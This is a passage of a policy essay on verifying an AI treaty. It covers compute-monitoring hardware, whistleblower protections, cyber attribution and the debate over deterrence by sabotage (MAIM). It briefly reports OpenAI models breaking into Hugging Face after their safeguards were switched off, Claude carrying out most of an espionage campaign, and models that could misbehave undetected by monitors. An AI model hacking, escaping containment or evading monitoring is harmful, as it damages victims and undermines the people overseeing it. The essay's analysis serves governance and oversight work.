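No one has built the full system yet, but some of its parts are already in commercial use. For example, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers have also programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues have tested their recording device only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. They expect a few engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar system and offers only a plan for a prototype.

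Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at the smuggling price of about $31,000 each, those limits are $310 million and $31 million. These are goals, not estimates, and it isn't clear that they would also cover paying guards for years. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, which looks optimistic because nobody has yet tested the system's parts together against professional hackers.

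One reader of the online draft expects the AI programs that judge whether a use is forbidden to cause many false alarms, which a cheat could exploit until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya had already listed the reliability of these programs as an open question. Simpler rules, such as a list of approved models, would avoid most of these judgments.

Another reader pointed out that the design assumes the cheater is a government. If a model misbehaves while its owner follows the rules, the model's traffic will still match its hashes. The software in the isolated environment could catch the misbehavior only by recognizing it in a sampled record.

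Training across several data centers is also difficult to check because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya suggests sampling these links at random, and expects future data centers to be large enough to handle the first stage of training individually. But a government that wants to evade monitoring may still spread out its training despite the extra cost.

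The most basic objection was that the system can't check data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this problem has to be solved first, and considers it more political than technical. The system therefore depends on inspectors to count chips and search for undeclared sites.

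## What can whistleblowers add?

The people who build an undeclared site know where it is. Insiders may also know what a computation was for, which inspectors can't learn from chip counts and power readings. An engineer could tell inspectors that a job declared as weather forecasting was training a forbidden model. She would still know this even if hackers had falsified the machine's records.

Secrecy is hard to keep in a large project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 on Meta's list for Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's list for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as suppliers and the workers who build and maintain data centers.

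### Channels for insiders

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments offer insiders legal protection, money, anonymous ways to report, and help across borders. US law already entitles people who expose securities violations to 10–30% of the resulting penalties. After Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over misused customer funds, three whistleblowers received $83 million.

A host government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors at all. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the treaty require regular meetings:

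1. The host names the employees who work on the relevant projects. Inspectors compare the list with publications, social media and the usual number of staff for such work.
2. The host sends these employees to a nearby office that the verifier guards. All visits last equally long, so a long conversation doesn't give anyone away.
3. Each employee reads the host's declarations about her own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. The verifier takes a hash of the files, to check that the host hasn't shown inspectors a different version.
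4. Inspectors ask questions within limits that both governments have agreed. If an inspector presses for trade secrets, the employee can tell her own government.

Interviews with employees can expose a violation even if the employees don't know about it. An electrician who wired a hall for 2,000 servers may not know their purpose, but he can tell that a declaration of 1,000 is wrong. Employees who know about a violation may contradict one another if they lie about it. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

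Another proposal is to offer whistleblowers asylum. The offer would need to include their families, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues rank whistleblowers as needing the least further research of the methods they list. Unlike regular meetings, a secret tip doesn't need the suspected country's consent.

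### How likely is someone to talk?

Suppose n people know about a secret project, and each has an independent probability p of reporting it. As with random checks of records, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 287 (all GPT-4 contributors) | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
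| 1,254 (Gemini) | 71% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that any one person who understands the project will blow the whistle, and a government can lower both p and the number of such people. If it divides a project of 287 people into compartments so that only 20 understand the purpose, the chance that at least one person blows the whistle falls from 94% to 18% at p = 1%. If it also picks those 20 for their loyalty and p drops to 0.1%, the chance is 2%.

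Fear also makes people's decisions depend on one another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and a 20% chance that it hasn't, in which case each person has a 5% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance that anyone in the group of 287 reports is now only about 20%. Adding more people barely raises that chance, because the same fear would silence them too.

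Automation may shrink these groups further. Baker and colleagues expect AI to replace some engineers, though leaders and data center workers would probably remain. They mention training the AI replacements to report violations. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know something worth reporting. But if hackers can tamper with the model, its reports are no more reliable than other digital records.

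Cheating on the monitoring itself involves more people. One researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A state would need a few people with these skills to defeat monitoring chips, so inspectors could try to meet most of the people who have them.

### Iraq and Russia

Before the 1991 Gulf War, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret nuclear weapons program, and none of them alerted the IAEA inspectors who were visiting Iraq's declared sites. After Iraq's defeat, a defector described equipment that enriched uranium with huge magnets. Inspectors went looking for it and in June 1991 photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The defector's information was useful because inspectors could act on it within weeks.

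The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had worked at the institute that developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Part of his job was to keep foreign spies from detecting traces of the work. In 1992 he revealed the program in a Moscow newspaper while Russia was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him and put him on trial, then dropped the case in 1994. His disclosure was accurate, but governments did little with it for decades. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

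### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law protecting private employees who warn about dangerous AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone fired in retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that, as of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to a committee.

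*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In October, three House members introduced a broader bill for whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Jan Schakowsky's office, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

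In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support Grassley's bill but point out several gaps. The bill leaves out employees of independent organizations that test a developer's models, and it doesn't stop a company from retaliating through a worker's visa. It protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could argue that even a token response was enough. The bill covers reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to an international inspectorate, so a treaty would need its own protection for whistleblowers.

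California's SB 53, in force since January, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report violations of the act or a danger of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues summarize catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovers an undeclared data center may have no evidence of a danger that large.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove it had another reason. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the danger is imminent. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so this protection would probably not cover a secret military project.

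China encourages insiders to report companies to its own authorities, and government guidance from 2019 called for rewarding and protecting them. But Chinese criminal law punishes giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations, with sentences of up to life in prison in serious cases. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended the prohibition to other documents and data related to national security. A Chinese engineer who spoke to a treaty inspector would therefore need an explicit exemption in Chinese law and a reason to believe the government would respect it.

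### What AI employees have disclosed

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter objecting to such agreements. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was still legal.

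Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet. Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days and, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same legislation.

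Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The commentary also reports that another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organizations. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

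Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees. The three researchers warned of a "chilling" effect (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). But employees kept talking to journalists. In late November, Axios reported on the fears of dozens of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic (relayed in Marcus, 2026, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*).

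Most of these disclosures were warnings about where companies were heading, and none exposed a hidden training run. Outsiders also revealed some incidents before insiders did. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that another incident went undisclosed for weeks until external investigators found it. Some OpenAI employees presumably knew sooner. So even in an open country, p may be well below 1% for any one incident, at least in the first few weeks.

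### Exposed sources and forged evidence

Hackers can make reporting much more dangerous. A government that can break into most computers could read messages to inspectors, track an employee's phone or steal a list of informants. Such a theft could expose every source on the list and deter others from reporting. Baker and colleagues note that encrypted connections and anonymity networks such as Tor don't protect someone whose computer has a backdoor or whose desk is under video surveillance.

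This makes in-person meetings more valuable. Inspectors could ban phones, take notes on paper and leave out names. They also have to protect sources after the meeting. If inspectors arrive at a secret site the morning after an interview, the host can guess who told them. They could hide the connection by waiting a few weeks and visiting several other sites first, though this gives the host more time to move the chips.

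Hackers can also forge evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. That March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the letters were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. A forger with access to a ministry's network could avoid that mistake by copying genuine letters, signatures and staff lists, and AI could imitate an official's writing style.

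A rival could plant forged documents to frame a country that is complying with a treaty. A guilty government might slip a few obvious forgeries to a real whistleblower so that inspectors dismiss everything she says. Inspectors therefore can't rely on a leaked file alone, even from an honest employee, because someone may have altered it before she copied it.

The best tips lead inspectors to something they can check physically. If an insider says that a warehouse contains 5,000 undeclared chips, inspectors can ask to enter and count them. A claim about what declared chips computed last month is harder to check. Inspectors would have to interview several people separately, preferably from different employers, and compare their accounts with power readings and deliveries. Physical checks also protect against insiders who lie for money or revenge. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only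 after independent confirmation.

### Can closed states silence their insiders?

A treaty that relies on insiders to report violations could favor closed states. American employees can resign publicly, talk to reporters and testify to lawmakers. A Chinese employee who spoke out about a secret state project could go to prison, and her family could suffer too. Whistleblowers might therefore expose American violations but few Chinese ones.

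American employees already talk to the press, so most of this imbalance exists without a treaty. Required meetings and asylum would add more on the Chinese side, where insiders have fewer ways to speak. If Beijing refused to send its engineers, or was caught sending impostors, inspectors could treat that like a refused site visit. Information also leaks from closed states, as the Reuters report on China's secret EUV prototype showed. But that project involved thousands of engineers, and a small military team would be easier to control.

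Verifiers can also take a country's openness into account when nobody reports anything. Suppose they estimate a 20% chance that a country is cheating and assume that an honest country produces no tips. In an open country, where a violation has a 94% chance of producing a report, silence lowers the estimate to about 1.5%. In a closed country, where that chance is only 20%, silence lowers it to about 17%. A credible tip justifies an inspection in either country, but silence from the closed one is almost no reason to inspect less.

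## Can attribution deter theft and cheating?

When a model is stolen, the victim's government usually has no informant among the thieves, so it may have to identify them from other evidence. Deterrence by denial persuades an attacker that he will probably fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades him that the punishment will outweigh what he gains. If skilled hackers can usually break in, denial works poorly for anything stored on a computer. Punishment can still work, but it requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack or violation well enough that others will act on the finding.

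### From a break-in to a culprit

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as work on three levels. Technical analysts find out how intruders got in and what they took. Operational analysts combine these findings with other intelligence and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because code rarely reveals a motive.

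| Clue | Example | How an intruder could avoid or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Reused servers | US prosecutors cited them when they charged five Chinese officers in 2014 | Rent new ones for each operation |
| Working hours | The same officers' systems went quiet for lunch, nights and weekends in Shanghai | Keep another country's hours |
| Language | The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang | Borrow someone else's slang |
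| Shared code | Duqu shared modules with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | Use public tools |
| Mistakes | The operator of the drug market Silk Road reused a username linked to his real name | Training and discipline |

Since intruders can fake many of these clues, investigators look for evidence outside the victim's network. In 1998 US officials discovered that spies had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and universities. Investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspected buildings, which might show new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

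Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high confidence. Officials often prefer to keep their evidence secret, but Rid and Buchanan favor publishing more, since details make an accusation credible and let other experts test it.

### Three suspects and one clue

Imagine that someone has stolen a model's weights and only countries A, B and C could have done it. From past behavior, investigators put the chances at 50%, 30% and 20%. They then find a tool that A often uses, although B and C might have planted it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability for each suspect:

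chance of guilt = prior × chance of the clue if guilty ÷ sum of the same product for all suspects.

| Suspect | Prior | Chance of leaving the clue if guilty | Chance of guilt after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Whether 73% is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, assume that a victim punishes a suspect when

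benefit of punishing the culprit ÷ cost of punishing an innocent > chance that the suspect is innocent.

If that ratio is one quarter, the victim needs to be more than 75% sure, so A escapes. An intercepted phone call could change this. If investigators would find such a call 40% of the time when A is guilty and 5% of the time when A is innocent, finding one raises the chance that A is guilty to 96%.

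Suppose that A starts attacking twice as often. With the same tool, the probability that A is guilty rises to 85%, and the probability that B is guilty falls from 22% to 13%. B has less to fear and may attack more, which in turn makes A less suspect. Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

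The model also predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate countries with a reputation for hacking and countries whose attacks are usually easy to identify, because a clue pointing to them is especially convincing. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

### When better attribution backfires

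Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes: missing an attack, blaming the wrong attacker, and seeing an attack where there was none. They prove that some improvements in detection and attribution always strengthen deterrence or leave it unchanged, while others can weaken it.

| Change in the victim's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is clear | Never weakens it |
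| Detecting more attacks, with culprits as easy to tell apart as before | Never weakens it |
| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong attacker | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is especially unclear | Can weaken it |
| More certainty about attacks the victim would punish anyway | Can weaken it |

A case with a single suspect explains the surprising last row. An alarm sounds after 75% of the suspect's attacks, and 25% of the time when there was no attack. The victim punishes only if guilt is at least 50% likely. The suspect can then attack at 25% of its opportunities before an alarm becomes strong enough evidence for punishment.

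Suppose the victim learns to recognize a piece of code that only this suspect uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks that set off the alarm. The victim will certainly punish those attacks. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence against the suspect, because a real attack might have contained it. The suspect can now attack at 33% of its opportunities before such alarms justify punishment, so the victim suffers more attacks even though it has better information.

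A victim can avoid some of this by committing in advance to how it will respond. Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment includes harsher punishment after some kinds of evidence and makes no attacker more aggressive. After very ambiguous evidence, it may be better to promise less punishment. In an earlier essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend aggressive retaliation when the attack's origin is clear and restraint when it isn't.

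They also show that adding a milder penalty can weaken deterrence, because the victim may be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. A public accusation is about the mildest penalty available. They also assume that a victim who is sure of the culprit always wants to punish, but real governments may hold back to protect trade deals and summits.

### Accusations against China

The best-known accusation of an AI-run attack came in November 2025, when Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the campaign described earlier, in which Claude performed most of the tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the attribution as made with high confidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains in detail how the operation worked but provides no evidence linking it to the Chinese state. Outsiders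 therefore have to trust Anthropic's attribution, and China's government routinely denies accusations of hacking.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. None of this would deter a state for long, since its hackers could open new accounts or run an open model on their own chips. Running an open model would also deprive investigators of their best evidence, the attackers' instructions, which Anthropic could study only because the attackers used its servers.

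The next accusations concerned copying models through their outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). On April 23, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale copying but named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that the timing was awkward because President Trump was about to visit Beijing.

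A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the White House memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models, and as a new round of technology controls. This is an academic view, not the Chinese government's official reply, but it shows that an accusation does little to settle a dispute when most of the public evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors.

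Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the April measures imposed no penalties. A bill that a House committee approved that month would require the government to publicly list the companies responsible, and would allow sanctions without requiring them. The article defends this discretion because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if the copying stopped. That makes sense for bargaining over a campaign already under way, but Baliga and colleagues' results suggest that a commitment that is harder to abandon would better deter the next one.

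*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had still not put any Chinese developer of open models on its export blacklist over copying. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Some of this work may predate the April accusation, since papers and patents take time to appear, but there is no sign that the accusation alone stopped the practice.

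Denying access seems to have had more effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to new limits on overseas data centers and OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger blocks on copying. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Neither measure requires proof of who did the copying, but they took effect together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

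### What AI changes

Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, expected AI to produce attack software that changes its methods during an operation, making misdirection easier. An AI agent can also work at any hour, write in any language and copy another group's style. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers relied mostly on public security tools, which provide little information about who is using them. If B and C could imitate A perfectly, the planted tool in the earlier example would be worthless as evidence, and the chances would return to 50%, 30% and 20%.

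AI also speeds up investigations. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the enormous amounts of data from the 2025 campaign, and mapped its full extent in ten days. This speed helps because, as Rid and Buchanan pointed out, political leaders may make decisions before investigators finish. But analyzing faked clues faster won't identify the culprit, so human sources, intercepted conversations and physical evidence become more valuable.

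Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski still object to saying that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The human role matters because sanctions are useless against a model but can give its owner a reason to contain it.

Accidents of this kind also give deliberate attackers an excuse, since a government caught stealing weights could claim that an escaped model did it. The excuse becomes more believable as real escapes become more common, just as B benefits when A attacks more often. The simplest answer is to hold states and companies responsible for attacks by systems they run, whether or not anyone ordered them. Penalties could be lower for an owner who reports the escape at once and hands over the records.

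### Cheating or a fault?

*Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) separates identifying who carried out an attack from establishing whether an attack occurred. When a check fails at a data center declared under a treaty, the host is the obvious main suspect. It is harder to tell whether the failure was caused by cheating, a broken part or an outsider trying to frame the host.

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centers, 10 of which are cheating. If the check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly fails 2% of honest sites, 9 cheats and about 20 honest sites will fail. A site that fails is therefore only about 31% likely to be cheating. A second failure raises this to about 95%, but only if the two checks' errors are independent. If a bad cable makes an honest site fail both times, the second check adds no evidence of cheating.

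A treaty could set out an escalation procedure in advance:

1. Within hours, both sides copy the records and leave the equipment in place.
2. Within three days, they repeat the check with equipment from another maker.
3. Within ten days, a joint team tests the suspect part while inspectors count chips, read the power meter and interview staff.
4. Within three weeks, a panel publishes its evidence and finds a violation, a fault or an unresolved case.

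The deadlines must be short because a host could finish a large training run within a month. The panel could leave a case unresolved, which could lead to more inspections but not sanctions. Without that option, it would have to accuse a possibly innocent country or clear a possibly guilty one.

Some cases stay unresolved for decades. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. Many intelligence officials disagreed, and experts still argue about it.

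Even a firm finding may come slowly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty on missiles, but its NATO allies did not jointly endorse the finding until December 2018. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty ended in 2019. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, either country would probably block a panel's finding against itself. The panel should therefore publish its evidence even when its members can't agree, so other governments can decide for themselves.

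False alarms weaken deterrence as well as wasting inspectors' time. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker considers how much an attack would raise its risk of punishment. If a host faces a 60% risk of punishment when it cheats and a 20% risk when it complies, only the difference of 40 percentage points deters it. Hosts should therefore have to replace equipment that often fails, even if nobody suspects them of cheating.

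### Violations that punishment can deter

Punishment works best against an operation that has to continue, such as a host that must fool a monitor every day, because the risk of exposure grows with time. If each intrusion has a 10% chance of leaving firm evidence of the culprit, 20 independent intrusions have an 88% chance of doing so at least once. Large operations also need offices, servers and staff, which can give investigators new leads.

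Exposure alone can interrupt such an operation. After the security company Mandiant published evidence against a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, the unit's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160, but then resumed. Rid and Buchanan warn that states may lose their fear of being caught if exposure brings no penalty. The penalty for secret training that violates a treaty could be sanctions, loss of access to foreign chips or the end of the other side's restraint. Each would hurt a government that expects to need the agreement for years.

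A single theft of model weights is much harder to deter, because the thief runs that 10% risk only once and keeps the copy either way. Even certain attribution wouldn't stop a government that considers the model worth any penalty, for instance because it expects the model to determine who wins a war. The victim would at least learn which country had its model, and might then consider attacking the data centers that run it.

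## Can the threat of sabotage restrain AI powers?

A government that fears a rival's AI could also attack the data center before training finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using that threat as a deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They were concerned that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, it might develop new weapons fast enough to overpower all other states, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Rivals who expected this would sabotage the project instead of waiting, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

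Nobody knows whether advanced AI would bring that much power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Washington think tank CNAS argues that a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically dominate the others. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the prospect of a decisive advantage may alarm governments and tempt them into preventive conflict while it is still deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

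### From spying to air strikes

The threat grows in steps, so that the target can back down before the next one:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center or the systems that power and cool it.
4. Missiles or aircraft strike the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

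Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff like this to happen anyway, and propose measures to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would not harden large data centers against sabotage, and would build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. Inspections and jointly controlled off-switches would come later. The standoff is supposed to last some years, until the two sides can agree on something more stable.

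The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a country threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear-armed country threatens to retaliate after an attack. The closest precedents are therefore attacks on weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the programs of Iran and North Korea. In 2022, Baum and colleagues proposed almost the reverse of MAIM, in which rival powers would threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts.

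In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike, and found none of them clearly present in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is the wrong standard, because a saboteur who wants to stop a project doesn't need to survive an attack first, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They are right about that, but the rival must still be able to see the project and recognize the danger, sabotage must set the project back far enough and soon enough, and the target must believe the threat.

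### Can a rival see the danger coming?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centers are visible but are an imperfect guide to progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a superintelligence project and order an attack. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Rivals would also have to watch many developers, at least a dozen in the United States alone.

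Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also say MAIM would improve visibility, because a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls that circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. Spies could provide the visibility instead. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to watch rival projects whatever happens, and describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Arnold thinks China gains more from this spying than the United States does, because Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate.

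The red line is a harder problem. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a company can get there in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that a developer may cross the line unintentionally, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. He thinks it may be too late to react once a recursion is under way.

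In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines don't have to be exact. Courts enforce laws that contain words like "reasonable", and American generals have suggested, without giving a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. That threat is vague, yet no one has taken down the US power grid. But a national blackout is a sudden event that everyone would notice. The automation of research may have no such moment, and a vague red line is much less useful when both sides can honestly disagree about whether anyone has crossed it.

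### Would sabotage work in time?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he never saw this stop AI development.

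Physical destruction also has limits. If an attacker destroyed every chip at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, Nvidia could replace them with less than three weeks' production, going by the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. Huawei would need about five weeks to replace the chips at Horinger. Replacing the buildings would take longer. Horinger took about 20 months to go from cleared land to a running data center. But a developer with several sites could move its work. An attack on chipmaking would do more lasting damage, but much of that industry is in Taiwan, where *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

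Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. Each attack shows that the attacker is serious and forces the target to spend money on protection instead of research. If the target carries on anyway, it reveals its intentions. This only partly answers the objection, because a year's delay is valuable if the two governments use it to negotiate, but not if the target uses it to build a better-protected data center.

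The attacker also needs enough time. Arnold cites a scenario in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years. That is probably long enough for a missile strike, but it may be too short to plan a cyberattack from scratch. According to CNAS (2025), sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI could shorten this work. Just Security reports that leading models went from near zero to 60% success on expert-level hacking challenges within a few months in 2025.

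Governments also need time to decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the US government could have carried out only by cutting short its normal procedures.

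### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that attacks a rival's data centers has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might risk American dominance rather than attack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of nuclear threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. But if fear of a nuclear response protects the American power grid from hackers, it may protect American data centers too, which would weaken their case.

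The two sides also disagree about norms. Governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage, and Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM can't work until that changes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials understand the stakes, and they argue that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

Some of this has begun to change in 2026. Iran bombed data centers in the Middle East, which a former Pentagon official cites as a warning in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*. But Iran did this during a war and wasn't trying to stop a particular AI project.

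In an August CNAS report, Stokes urged Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options he discusses include missile strikes, but he suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, called the idea extremely reckless but noted that a think tank's report isn't government policy.

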